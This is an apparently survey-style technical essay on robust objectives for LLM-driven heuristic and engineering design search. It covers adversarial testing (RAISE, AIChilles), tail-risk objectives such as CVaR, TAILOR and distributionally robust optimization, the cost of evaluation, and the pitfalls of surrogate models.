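EoH's heuristic was brittle, with more than twice the waste of best fit on new distributions. RAISE mostly fixed this, but its advantage over best fit depends on ε. RAISE's main results use ε = 0.002, the value that gave the least waste on these tests. With it, RAISE averages 1.95% waste across all 60 combinations of distribution, capacity and number of items, compared with about 2.10% for best fit, although best fit is slightly ahead on the smallest problems. An engineer without data from the new distributions would have had to guess this value, and with 0.005 or 0.010 RAISE only about matches best fit.

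Removing the inner search raised RAISE's average waste from 1.95% to 3.60%, which is good evidence that the attacks help. The evidence for limiting their distance is mixed. Average waste rose to only 2.01% without the distance constraint, but to 5.96% without the step that pulls candidates back. These changes seem nearly the same, so it is hard to explain why their effects differ so much.

On the other two tasks, RAISE had less lost performance to recover. Its schedules for 20 machines were about 1% shorter than those of the best rival method, and its advantage in vehicle routing was at most 0.4%. With 15 vehicles, EoH did slightly better than RAISE.

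Almost all of RAISE's extra computation goes into running heuristics. A RAISE run used about 17,880 evaluations, compared with 5,000 for EoH, but each made 1,000 LLM calls and cost about $1.79. The attacks and re-scoring account for roughly 2,900 of RAISE's evaluations, and the other 15,000 come from testing each heuristic on a longer list of problems. The run took two hours with 20 evaluations in parallel, but a similar increase would add much more time if each evaluation were a long simulation.

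*ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM in both searches, to write the heuristics and the programs that generate difficult problems. On standard round-trip problems with 400 cities, ACEvo's heuristic was 0.86% from the optimum and FunSearch's was 0.74%. On the problems ACEvo had evolved, FunSearch's gap rose to 10.0%, and ACEvo's heuristic did better than its rivals. That comparison favours ACEvo, because its heuristics had adapted to this kind of problem during the search.

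### AIChilles as a test for every candidate

Zhou and colleagues also put AIChilles inside an optimization loop, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether it could prevent the weaknesses it had found. After each new program, AIChilles spent 100 steps searching for valid workloads on which the program did worse than the human original. If it found one, the program received a penalty of −100, and the LLM was given the workload and the type of weakness. The penalty presumably replaced the score instead of reducing it, since subtracting 100 points from a transaction scheduler that scores 4,081 would barely affect its rank.

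For comparison, another version of the loop had no such test but warned the LLM in its prompt about all four types of weakness. The table shows how much each version improved on the original program's benchmark score:

| Task | Ordinary search | Warning in the prompt | AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs | 19.9% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Transaction scheduling | 49.8% | 16.9% | 3.9% |
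| Load balancing | 11.9% | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Reordering tables for LLM prompts | 5.5% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Data transfer between clouds | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

Despite the warning, AIChilles found at least one type of weakness in every task, and two types in both model placement and transaction scheduling. In those two tasks, the warning also removed much of the gain. With AIChilles in the loop, the final programs had no weakness that the tool could find, but the gain disappeared in model placement and almost disappeared in transaction scheduling.

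In load balancing, the score instead rose from 0.141 in the ordinary search to 0.153. This score rewards speed as well as balance, so rejecting slow programs may have helped to raise it. The workloads that broke the current design may also have helped the LLM write a better rule. However, with only one reported result per version, the difference could be due to chance.

A clean result from AIChilles is weaker evidence here because the loop used AIChilles to select the programs. The programs still need testing with a different method or with fresh workloads from real use.

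One full AIChilles search on the model-placement task cost $8.95 in LLM fees and used 2.4 CPU-hours. That is cheap for checking one finished program, but a full search on each of 100 candidates would cost $895 and use 240 CPU-hours. The 100-step check is probably cheaper than a full search. An optimization loop could save more by checking only candidates that would otherwise become the new best.

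### Why Robusta improved the average and AIChilles often erased gains

Robusta keeps a heuristic if its largest gap to the optimum shrinks, even if it does slightly worse on some other inputs. AIChilles, by contrast, penalizes a program for a single weakness on any workload.

If cooling controller A is the original, neither B nor C can replace it under the AIChilles rule, so the loop would keep A and report no gain, as happened in model placement. A rule like Robusta's amounts to minimizing the highest regret, so it would choose B, which also has a lower expected cost than A.

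The originals also left different amounts of room for improvement. Microsoft's routing heuristic had a known flaw that a different order of decisions could fix. It took up to 120 seconds on the test network, and Robusta's heuristics were allowed the same time, which was enough for fairly elaborate calculations. In model placement, the evolved programs gained much of their advantage by searching for longer than the original, and AIChilles penalizes a large enough slowdown. Robusta could also use a different heuristic in each region, while AIChilles required one program to perform well on every workload.

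The two averages measure different things. Karimi and colleagues describe their held-out inputs in several places as adversarial, so Robusta's average is probably over difficult traffic and may not reflect its performance on ordinary traffic. Zhou and colleagues report gains on the original benchmark, which contains none of the breaking workloads. A program that scored lower on the benchmark in order to avoid a crash elsewhere would look worse in their table, even if it were better in use. The two results therefore do not establish that formal analysis preserves average performance and that testing by AI agents harms it.

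A less strict rule might keep more of the gains. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) describes one such rule for an LLM-driven loop that works on software for verifying hardware designs. A new program must pass every correctness check and improve the score on a fixed workload "without unacceptable regressions". An AIChilles loop could likewise reject any candidate that crashes but tolerate small losses of quality. If it allowed a loss of up to 3 units in each kind of weather, controller B could replace A, but C would still fail because it does 8 units worse on an ordinary day.

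## Tail averages and distributionally robust objectives

A design with a good average score can still fail disastrously in rare scenarios, but ranking designs by their worst case can make the choice depend on a single scenario. One compromise is to average the score over only the worst scenarios, such as the worst 10% of days. This tail average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and is common in finance. Related methods average over all scenarios but allow for errors in the scenarios' probabilities.

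### Averaging over the worst fraction

Take cooling controller B and the worst half of its weather. Heatwaves supply 10% of days and scenario 3 supplies 20%, so the other 20% must come from scenario 2, the next most expensive:

CVaR = (0.1 × 24 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.2 × 14) / 0.5 = 16.8.

| Weather included | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16.6 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| Worst 50% | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
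| Worst 30% | 28.0 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Worst 10% | 40.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 |

When the fraction α is 100%, CVaR is the plain average, and in this example it equals the highest cost when α is 10% or less. B has the lowest CVaR until α falls to 32.5%, and C has the lowest below that. Somebody has to choose α, just as with the weight k in a mean-plus-spread score. But unlike that score, CVaR never penalizes an improvement. Cutting B's cost on ordinary days from 13 to 8 raises its standard deviation but leaves its average over the worst half at 16.8.

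In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives CVaR without sorting the scenarios. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, build their analysis on it:

CVaR(x) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(f(x, s) − t, 0)] }.

Here t is a threshold, and the second term counts only the cost above it. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of scenarios above t, divided by α. The two effects balance when a fraction α of the scenarios lies above t. For B with α = 0.5, the best threshold is 14, which gives 14 + (0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 2)/0.5 = 16.8. Thresholds of 13 and 16 give 17.0 and 17.6.

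A conventional solver can choose t together with the design, and the problem stays convex if the cost is convex in the design variables. An AI optimizer with a black-box score can estimate the tail average without the formula by running the design in N random scenarios and averaging the highest αN costs.

Percentiles look similar to tail averages but, as *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) explains, they leave out the size of the worst results. The cost that each controller exceeds on no more than 10% of days is 22 for A, 16 for B and 18 for C, so B ranks best by this criterion. B would still rank best if its cost in a heatwave rose from 24 to 2,400. The magnesium stent's score was also a percentile, so the strain in its six worst crowns could have risen to any level without changing the score. An average over the worst tenth of the crowns would have included all six.

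### When the probabilities are uncertain

CVaR still relies on one set of probabilities, which may come from a mild year or a small sample. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces that single distribution with an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains every distribution the engineer considers plausible, and looks for the design with the lowest expected cost under the least favourable one:

minimize over x: max E[f(x, s)] with s drawn from Q, for Q in 𝒫.

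*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Many current methods instead use the set of all distributions within some distance, called the radius, of a reference distribution, which is often the observed frequencies.

One simple measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a radius of δ, the least favourable distribution moves a share δ of the probability from a design's cheapest scenario to its most expensive one. For A, each moved share replaces a cost of 10 with a cost of 40. The highest expected costs are therefore

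A: 16.6 + 30δ, B: 15.0 + 11δ, C: 18.1 + δ.

These formulas hold up to δ = 0.4, where no ordinary days are left to move. B is the best choice until δ reaches 0.31, and C is best after that. At δ = 0.31, heatwaves would come on 41% of days instead of 10%, so an operator who finds that implausible should keep B.

The method can also correct the earlier mistake of picking A from a plain average over the mild year. For that year's weather, the highest expected costs are 12.4 + 30δ for A and 13.7 + 11δ for B, so B becomes the better choice once δ exceeds about 0.07, and C becomes the best above 0.44. The true climate lies at a distance of 0.3 from the mild year, but the engineer didn't need to know this distance accurately, because any radius between 0.07 and 0.44 would have led to B, the right controller. If the set contains the true distribution, the highest expected cost is also an upper limit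 on the true expected cost. At δ = 0.3, the limit for B is 17.0, and its true expected cost is 15.0.

### CVaR and the standard deviation as special cases

Kuhn and colleagues describe a theorem that connects the two approaches. Any risk measure that satisfies a few consistency rules, as CVaR does, equals the highest expected cost over some set of distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no scenario's probability exceeds 1/α times its original value. With α = 0.5, probabilities can at most double. In the worst case for B, heatwaves rise to 20% of days and scenario 3 to 40%, scenario 2 makes up the remaining 40%, and the expected cost is again 16.8. Minimizing CVaR over the worst half therefore protects a design against a forecast that understates the frequency of bad weather by up to a factor of two.

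Another common set uses the chi-square distance between a new distribution q and the reference p:

χ² = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

A result in the same survey implies that the expected cost under q exceeds the expected cost under p by at most √χ² times the standard deviation σ under p. In a set of radius r, the highest expected cost is therefore at most

mean + √r · σ.

When the set is small, the worst-case expected cost reaches this limit exactly. The least favourable distribution raises the probability of scenarios with costs above the mean and lowers the probability of those below it, in proportion to their distance from the mean. The limit is the mean-plus-spread score with k = √r, so the switch from B to C at k = 1.07 corresponds to a radius of 1.15.

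In a larger set the two scores differ, because the formula would need negative probabilities for the lowest-cost scenarios, which no real distribution has. A DRO objective gives every scenario a weight of zero or more, so it can never get worse when a cost falls. The mean-plus-spread score can, and at k = 2 it rated B worse after B's cost on ordinary days had fallen. The true highest expected cost at r = 4 is 21.3 for both versions of B.

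### Reaching scenarios outside the sample

Chi-square sets, sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and most of the total-variation sets that researchers use only change the weights of scenarios already in the reference distribution. If the hottest day in a sample reached 35 °C, no distribution in these sets includes a day at 38 °C, however large the radius.

The Wasserstein distance does not have this limit. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the least effort needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where effort is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves. With a radius of 1 °C, the set includes a climate in which every day is 1 °C warmer and one in which a tenth of the days are 10 °C warmer.

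*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) argues that Wasserstein sets protect designs against rare events for which Kullback–Leibler sets give inadequate protection. Wasserstein sets also produced more realistic worst cases in a numerical test in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016). However, reweighting leads to problems that solvers can handle under milder assumptions, according to *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020).

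The difference is larger still for an AI optimizer, because a reweighting objective needs only the costs that the score function has already computed, while a Wasserstein objective depends on costs in scenarios that nobody has simulated. Engineers can sometimes bound those costs. If moving a scenario by one unit never changes the cost by more than L, the expected cost under any distribution in a set of radius r is at most the sample average plus rL. For example, if a controller's cost changes by at most 2 per degree and the radius is 1 °C, its expected cost is at most 2 above the sample average.

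This works for a smooth physical system but rarely for a program. The Fourier-transform program in Gallego's tests lost all of its advantage at the next power of two, so assuming a small L would have been falsely reassuring. The alternative is to simulate nearby scenarios and look for bad ones, as RAISE does within a limited attack distance.

Someone also has to define the distance between two scenarios. Two temperatures are easy to compare, but it is far from obvious how large a temperature difference should count as equal to a failed pump.

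### Choosing the radius

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein set gives the familiar sample average when its radius is zero, and the ordinary worst-case problem when its radius equals the greatest distance between any two scenarios. A very large radius can make the data irrelevant. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that, as the radius grows without limit, the best investment portfolio divides the money equally among all assets, whatever their past returns.

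Between the extremes, one option is to make the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review*, give the rule for reweighting sets. Suppose there are m kinds of scenario and N independent observations. For large N, the quantity N · χ² between the true and observed frequencies approximately follows a standard distribution, the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With four kinds of weather and 95% confidence, the rule gives

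r = 7.8 / N.

This rule accounts only for sampling error. If the engineer treats the mild year as 365 independent days, the radius is 0.021, and A still scores better on the objective, because B scores better only when the radius exceeds 0.14. Hot days come in runs, so counting each week as one observation is more realistic. The radius is then 0.15, and B scores slightly better. But the true climate is at a chi-square distance of 0.68 from the mild year, far outside either set, so the 95% guarantee fails in both cases. An engineer who suspects that next year will differ from last year has to enlarge the set by judgment.

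A designer can avoid these formulas by trying several radii and keeping the one whose design does best on separate scenarios, but the final test then needs new scenarios.

### TAILOR: the tail of the difference from a baseline

A high cost can mean that the scenario is hard instead of that the design is bad, a problem that regret also addresses. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, deal with this in TAILOR, a system from several of the researchers who built Robusta. It runs the new heuristic x′ and an existing one x on the same workload s and computes the difference in cost,

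Δ(s) = f(x′, s) − f(x, s).

A negative Δ is an improvement. The AI optimizer minimizes the paired CVaR, which is Karimi and colleagues' term for the average Δ over the 5% of workloads where Δ is highest.

This objective comes with a guarantee about the optimum, although nobody has to compute the optimum. Let X(s) be the original heuristic's gap, meaning how far its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost for workload s. The new heuristic's gap is X + Δ. For any two thresholds t and u,

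max(X + Δ − t − u, 0) ≤ max(X − t, 0) + max(Δ − u, 0),

because the positive part of a sum is never larger than the sum of the positive parts. Putting this into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with the best t for X and the best u for Δ, gives

CVaR(X + Δ) ≤ CVaR(X) + CVaR(Δ).

Mathematicians call this property subadditivity, and percentiles lack it. If the paired CVaR is negative, the new heuristic's average gap over its own worst 5% of workloads is smaller than the original's over its worst 5%. The overall average of Δ can't exceed its average over the worst 5%, so the average cost falls too.

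A negative paired CVaR requires the new heuristic to beat the original on at least 95% of workloads, and ties don't count. Suppose controller B replaces A, and the differences in cost (B minus A) are 3, 0, −6 and −16. B costs 3 more on ordinary days, which make up 40% of the total, so the paired CVaR over the worst 5% is +3 and TAILOR would not certify B. Yet B reduces the gap to the best of the three controllers over the worst 5% of days from 21 to 5. AIChilles is stricter than TAILOR because it rejects a program for one bad workload, so it would also reject B.

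TAILOR first checks whether a certificate is possible. If an easily computed lower bound on the cost shows that the original is already optimal on more than 5% of workloads, nothing can beat it on 95% of them. The check ruled out one of eight benchmarks, where a standard rule for sharing jobs among identical machines met the lower bound on 35.5% of workloads.

### Three cloud tasks

In the first task, a GPU serves requests to an LLM in batches of limited capacity. Requests arrive one at a time, and a rule must accept or reject each of them without knowing what will follow. The original rule accepts requests in order of arrival. Karimi and colleagues ran an agentic optimizer with Claude Opus 5 five times per objective on two days of records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, then tested the results on five later days. All gains and losses in the table are percentages of the original rule's average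 value per stream of requests, and a plus sign in the last column means a loss:

| What the search minimized | Average gain | Streams with a loss | Average change in cost over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Average difference, with added hard streams | 39.0% | 10.4% | +12.2% |
| RAISE's objective and attacks | 35.5% | 7.4% | +8.6% |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
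| 99th percentile of the difference | 8.7% | Under 0.01% | −4.6% |
| Paired CVaR | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | −6.0% |

The heuristics that minimized the average rejected low-value requests to save capacity for higher-value ones. This works well in long streams, but when a stream ends early, the saved capacity goes unused. The heuristics from the paired-CVaR search limited how many requests they rejected early on. Their results also varied much less between runs than those of the 95th-percentile search, with a standard deviation in average gain of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.9.

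Adding hard streams to the search didn't prevent losses, because the optimizer still averaged them with the easy ones. The test of RAISE is less informative because its attacks changed the value of requests but not the length of streams, and short streams caused most of the losses.

With this protection, TAILOR's average gain was less than half as large. An operator who cares only about the total value of accepted requests would do better with the heuristics that minimized the average, because their gains on most streams far outweigh their losses on the rest. Paired CVaR makes sense if a loss on a short stream does harm that the total doesn't show, for instance to a customer who sends few requests.

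The other two tasks involved no such sacrifice. One assigns virtual machines to as few physical machines as possible. Paired CVaR improved the average by 8.5%, about a seventh more than minimizing the average did, and improved the worst 5% by 4.9% instead of 3.9%. The other task chooses server locations close to clients. Paired CVaR improved the average by 7.8%, compared with 4.7% when minimizing the average, and produced a gain of 0.57% over the worst 5% instead of a loss of 0.65%. The larger average gains are surprising because, with an exact search, no objective could beat minimizing the average on the workloads used for scoring. The paired objective probably led an imperfect search to better rules, or to rules that transferred better to other workloads.

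### Certificates on six of seven benchmarks

A negative paired CVaR in a sample may still hide rare losses, so TAILOR tests the finished heuristic on about 28,000 fresh workloads and computes an upper limit on the true value. The calculation replaces a small share ε of the tail with M, the largest loss that the heuristic could possibly cause:

limit = [ (0.05 − ε) · (average Δ over the worst 0.05 − ε of the sample) + ε · M ] / 0.05.

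For 99% confidence and 28,000 workloads, ε = √(ln(100)/56,000), or about 0.009. M therefore gets 18% of the weight, even if no test workload has a loss close to M. If the limit is negative, TAILOR certifies the heuristic.

TAILOR succeeded at least once on six of seven benchmarks. With five searches on each benchmark, 24 of the 35 heuristics earned a certificate. All five earned one in batch admission, in virtual-machine packing and in a packing task where the program sees every item in advance. Four did in network routing, three in server placement and two in a task that matches pairs as they arrive. None did in a second packing task, where items arrive one at a time, even when Karimi and colleagues tried other models and search methods.

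The 99% confidence applies to each heuristic separately. Thirty of the 35 results came from random samples, so the chance that at least one of their certificates is wrong could be as high as 30%. For virtual-machine packing, Karimi and colleagues evaluated every instance in a fixed collection of 15 machine groups over 96 hours. That result has no sampling error, but it doesn't cover later demand.

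Whether a heuristic gets a certificate depends heavily on M. Some programs also ran the original heuristic and returned the better solution, so they could never do worse than the original and M was zero. Two server-placement programs lacked this check. Their M was so large that the limit reached 372% of the original's average cost, so neither got a certificate, although their measured tails had improved.

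Engineers can add such a check to any program that plans a complete solution before acting, whatever objective was used to design it. The check ensures that solutions are no worse than the old program's, but it requires running both programs. A program that must decide as requests arrive can't use it, because it can't undo its decisions. The check also doesn't prevent slowdowns. Most of the server-placement heuristics exceeded their time limit on new workloads, although TAILOR had rejected slow candidates during the search.

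The certificates understate the improvement. On 28,000 server-placement problems small enough to solve exactly, the original heuristic's average gap over its worst 5% was 2,173. The five generated heuristics reduced it by 1,685 to 2,157, while their paired CVaRs guaranteed reductions of only 6 to 28.

### CVaR-RMD: ranking by the tail of the cost itself

*CVaR-RMD* (Cui and Niu, 2026) makes a smaller change to the usual loop. The system ranks heuristics by their average loss over the worst 10% of scenarios. The loss compares each result with a reference for the same scenario, such as a standard heuristic's result. A crash, a timeout or an invalid solution counts as a loss of 25. The prompt also lists the scenarios in which the parent program did worst.

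Cui and Niu tested it with GPT-4o on bin packing, vehicle routing and scheduling jobs on a line of machines, with 15 searches per task. Compared with an otherwise identical loop that ranked by the average, CVaR ranking reduced the loss over the worst 10% of held-out scenarios by 6.0%, 5.7% and 4.9%. The average loss fell slightly in the first two tasks and was practically unchanged in the third. (For bin packing, Cui and Niu give a fall of 3.8%, but their separate results for three kinds of item sizes imply less than 1%.)

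The advantage grew on problems larger than those used in the search, where the loss over the worst 10% was 7.8% lower and the share of failed runs fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. On public test collections not used in the search, the tail loss was 6% to 9% lower. An example from bin packing suggests why. Ranking by the average favoured a heuristic that always chose the tightest fit, which left gaps too small for later items. Ranking by CVaR favoured one that sometimes chose a looser fit, which kept a useful space open.

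Cui and Niu also compared several ranking rules with the same number of program runs. The figures are averages over the three tasks:

| Ranking rule | Average loss | Worst 10% | Highest loss | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.47 | 10.03 | 15.72 | 2.3% |
| Average plus standard deviation | 6.44 | 9.70 | 15.12 | 1.7% |
| 90th percentile | 6.49 | 9.71 | 14.98 | 1.6% |
| Average, with hard scenarios sampled more often | 6.46 | 9.66 | 14.81 | 1.5% |
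| Highest loss | 6.61 | 9.62 | 14.32 | 1.3% |
| CVaR | 6.45 | 9.50 | 14.55 | 1.4% |

CVaR did best on the measure it optimized, but the mean-plus-spread score achieved about 60% of that gain. Ranking by the highest loss produced the fewest failures but the worst average. Any of these rules would have clearly improved tail results over the plain average, and the choice among them mattered less.

### Few results in the tail

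The worst 10% of 64 scenarios is only about six results, so luck can easily change the ranking. CVaR-RMD tests all its heuristics on 64 new scenarios in each round and adds the results to the old ones until the best heuristics have at least 512. When Cui and Niu turned this accumulation off, the loss over the worst 10% rose from 9.50 to 10.22, slightly worse than when heuristics were ranked by their average loss. Narrowing the tail to the worst 5% raised the average loss from 6.45 to 6.57 and didn't improve the loss over the worst 10%.

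Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated CVaR can grow in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst cases being averaged. If costs have a finite variance, the error also shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of scenarios. Moving from the plain average to the worst 5% can then multiply the error by 20, which would take 400 times as many scenarios to offset. If costs follow a normal distribution, however, the standard error over the worst 5% is only about 2.5 times that of the plain average, so about six times as many scenarios are enough.

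The amount by which luck inflates the winner's score also grows in proportion to the standard error. TAILOR reduces the noise by comparing both heuristics on the same workload, which cancels the shared effect of the workload's difficulty on their scores.

More data doesn't always make the choice stable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example with two options, one of which truly has the lower CVaR, where changing a single observation can reverse the choice. The probability of drawing a sample this sensitive shrinks slowly as the sample size N grows, in some versions only about as fast as 1/√N. The costs in the example have infinite variance, so the choice should be more stable in a problem where the cost has an upper limit.

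### Conditions the objective never sees

Neither CVaR nor a reweighting set can protect a design against kinds of scenarios missing from the sample. Karimi and colleagues note that TAILOR's certificates apply only to the workload distribution used in the test.

Scoring heuristics on small cases instead of large ones is also risky. Karimi and colleagues evolved heuristics, scoring each by the largest gap they could find on problems small enough to solve exactly. In the packing task with arriving items, these heuristics did worse than the original on 11% of larger workloads, compared with 0.08% for heuristics from the paired-CVaR search.

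A tail objective also adds little when a design does equally well in every scored scenario. This problem is well known in machine learning, where a large neural network can fit all its training examples. If every training error is zero, the average, the CVaR and the highest expected error over any reweighting are also zero, so none of them helps select a model that will do better on new data.

Programs can reach the same state with a special branch for each scored scenario, as Opus's sampling program did. It was scored at three dimensions and had an error at a fourth. Weighting the worst of the three more heavily would not have exposed that error, but drawing a new dimension in each round probably would have.

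## What robust evaluation costs in compute and performance

Testing a design in more scenarios takes more computing, and the total follows from a simple identity. If an optimizer tries n candidates, runs each in N scenarios at a cost of c per run, and spends p on the model calls behind each candidate, then

total cost = n · N · c + n · p.

### From two-hour simulations to ten-millisecond tests

Starostina and colleagues tested 15 stent designs, including the original, under one load case. Each simulation took about two hours on one CPU, for a total of 30 CPU-hours, and the model calls cost $19.44. The run lasted 35 hours because software licences rarely allowed two simulations at once.

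Testing each design in five scenarios would have taken 75 simulations, or 150 CPU-hours. The LLM bill would also have risen somewhat. Only $1.81 of the actual bill paid for text the LLM wrote. The rest paid for reprocessing the conversation, which would have been longer with five sets of results per design.

If each design is tested in five scenarios, the old budget of 15 simulations is enough to test three designs, the original and two new ones. The agent's first round had three new designs, and only one was a valid improvement. Testing two of the three, chosen at random, would have missed that one a third of the time.

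The first four of the 15 simulations produced three quarters of the improvement. Ten of the other eleven could have checked robustness by testing the original and the best new design in five more scenarios each, though this would have meant giving up the last eight percentage points of improvement. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but an engineer can switch from searching to testing once the gains are no larger than the noise.

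The fuller stent model took 17 hours to run for the original design and 39 for the redesign. Together, the two runs took 56 hours, nearly twice as long as all the simulations in the search. At those rates, running the model on 15 designs would take between 255 and 585 hours.

By contrast, testing software often takes little compute. If a scheduling rule takes 10 milliseconds per scenario, testing 200 candidates in 100 scenarios each takes 200 seconds. The model calls use far more compute. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 logged searches and found that one candidate takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. Two hundred candidates therefore use between 3 and 8 million tokens. As long as N · c, the compute for running all the scenarios, stays below p, the compute for generating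 the candidate, testing less than doubles the total per candidate. Saving compute is therefore not a good reason to score a fast program on only three input sizes.

Mashak and Schrum allowed 50,000 evaluations per run for a power-grid problem and 5,000 for each of their other problems. Testing every design in five scenarios would raise 5,000 evaluations to 25,000, which is practical if each takes a second but not if each takes an hour.

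### Using the same scenarios for every candidate

If designs A and B run in the same k random scenarios, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 · cov_AB) / k,

where cov_AB is the covariance of their scores. With separate scenarios the covariance term disappears. If the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.9, ten shared scenarios separate the two designs as well as a hundred separate ones for each.

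The measured benefit can be much smaller. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*) evolved programs that coordinate an LLM's calls and tools when it answers questions. They replayed 24 searches, revealing only 60 of 300 scores for most programs, and checked how often this was enough to rank two closely matched programs correctly. The ranking was correct 62.6% of the time when each program had its own random questions, 64.9% when the programs shared random questions, and 73.2% when they shared questions the researchers had chosen as informative.

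A question counted as informative if some of the first ten programs got it right and others got it wrong. This rule can make a test narrow again. If every early cooling controller survives a heatwave, the rule drops the heatwave as uninformative, and a later, more aggressive controller that would fail in one can pass the test. An engineer who selects scenarios this way should keep the severe ones regardless. The optimizer can also overfit to a fixed shared set.

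### Dropping weak candidates early

Successive halving runs all candidates in a few scenarios, keeps the better ones, runs those in more scenarios, and repeats. Racing adds scenarios one at a time and drops a candidate once a statistical test shows that it is worse than its rivals.

In *AdaEva*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added both methods to three LLM-driven search systems. With the same number of evaluations, the systems could examine 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as they could when running every candidate on every scored problem. The final programs also did better on held-out problems, which mostly differed from the scored ones in size or origin. Full evaluation ranked worst or second worst in 11 of the 14 combinations of system, task and model. Racing ranked best in eight but second worst in two.

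The number of problems needed varied a lot between tasks. Racing used about seven problems per candidate in bin packing, where a test group of candidates ranked in the same order on every scored problem, and about 23 in a varied collection of mathematical functions. On the functions, a search that scored each candidate on a single problem reached 0.20 on a quality scale, while every other strategy exceeded 0.33.

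Nguyen and colleagues did not count the extra model calls. Testing five times as many candidates takes about five times as many calls, so racing can increase total compute when p is larger than N · c.

Early rejection can also favour brittle designs. Five randomly chosen days include no heatwave 59% of the time, and it is then a matter of chance whether cooling controller A or B is kept. Including a heatwave in the first five scenarios prevents this.

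When the goal is to minimize a design's highest cost across scenarios, the optimizer can stop testing a design once its cost in one scenario exceeds the current best design's highest cost. This doesn't change the final choice. Suppose the current best design is C, with a highest cost of 19. A new design that costs 24 in a heatwave cannot beat it, whatever it costs in other weather. Running the hardest scenario first would reject both A and B after one simulation each instead of four.

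### Testing lightly during the search and thoroughly at the end

A search needs some feedback on every round, but it needs precise scores only when choosing the final design. Luo and colleagues built a system, EvalAlloc, on this idea. It tests the first 10 of 80 programs on all 300 questions and the other 70 on 60 questions each:

10 · 300 + 70 · 60 = 7,200 runs,

or 30% of the 24,000 that full testing would take. Successive halving then picks the winner from all the programs, reusing earlier results.

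With this final stage, the total was about 45% of 24,000 runs. The average test score was 0.708 in one search system and 0.723 in another, compared with 0.697 and 0.709 for full testing. Each figure comes from only three searches per benchmark, so the gains may be noise, but there was no sign of a loss. Skipping the final stage cut the total by another 16 percentage points in the first system and lowered its average score to 0.691. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the scored ones, so these results don't show how the programs would handle unfamiliar conditions.

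Counting runs overstates the saving when some runs use more compute than others. In the first system, EvalAlloc used 52% as many runs as full testing but 65% as many tokens, partly because better programs tended to use more tokens per question.

Some candidates may not need to be evaluated. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026), a search that skipped evaluating half its candidates made slower progress on its training problems, but one version of it had the best test results among the methods compared. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes an LLM agent that decides how much to evaluate each program.

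Saving all the tests for the end is riskier because a final check can only choose among the designs the search produced. When Luo and colleagues gave the search no scores and used successive halving only to pick the winner, the averages fell to 0.678 and 0.640.

### Cheap simulations and surrogate models

The stent search lowered c in the usual way, with a simple simulation to guide it and a detailed one to check a few designs. However, the simple simulation left out crimping, so the search could not penalize designs whose crowns touch when fully crimped. If every finalist had that fault, the detailed simulation would reveal it too late to find a better design.

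A surrogate model reduces compute further by replacing the simulation with a fast statistical prediction. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) supplies surrogates for 103 aerodynamic design tasks. A full simulation of its delta wing takes about 450 CPU-hours, while the surrogate takes a tenth of a second on a GPU. If a surrogate accepts flight conditions as inputs, evaluating extra scenarios takes almost no additional compute.

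Training a surrogate can take more compute than the simulations it replaces. For an uncrewed combat aircraft, Fazliani and colleagues trained a surrogate on 3,570 simulations and reported a speedup of about 1,600 times. At roughly an hour of GPU time per simulation, the training data would take about 4,000 GPU-hours. That is worthwhile for a search over thousands of designs, or for several projects that share the surrogate, but not for a study with 15 simulations.

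Optimizers can also exploit a surrogate's errors. When Fazliani and colleagues minimized the drag of a passenger car, every optimizer produced cars with very low predicted drag but unrealistic, drooping rear ends. The benchmark includes no flow simulation for cars, so the team could not measure their true drag. The team's diagnostic tool recommended a minimum ground clearance at the rear.

Even a surrogate that is accurate on average can make larger errors on the designs an optimizer chooses. The airfoil surrogate has average drag errors of 0.37% in smooth flow and 2.0% after a stall, relative to a conventional flow solver. But when an optimizer maximized the ratio of lift to drag at one condition, the prediction for its best design was off by about 9%, and predictions for some intermediate designs were off by 18%. Fazliani and colleagues attribute these larger errors to the ratio, which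 amplifies errors, and to designs at the edge of the surrogate's reliable range.

On a task that minimized drag over several conditions, the error was at most 2.67%. Several conditions may well make a surrogate harder to exploit, because an error in one of them has less influence on the score. But the two tasks had different objectives, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right. In either case, the final candidates need to be run in the full simulation, and adding those results to the training data helps correct the surrogate where the optimizer found its errors.

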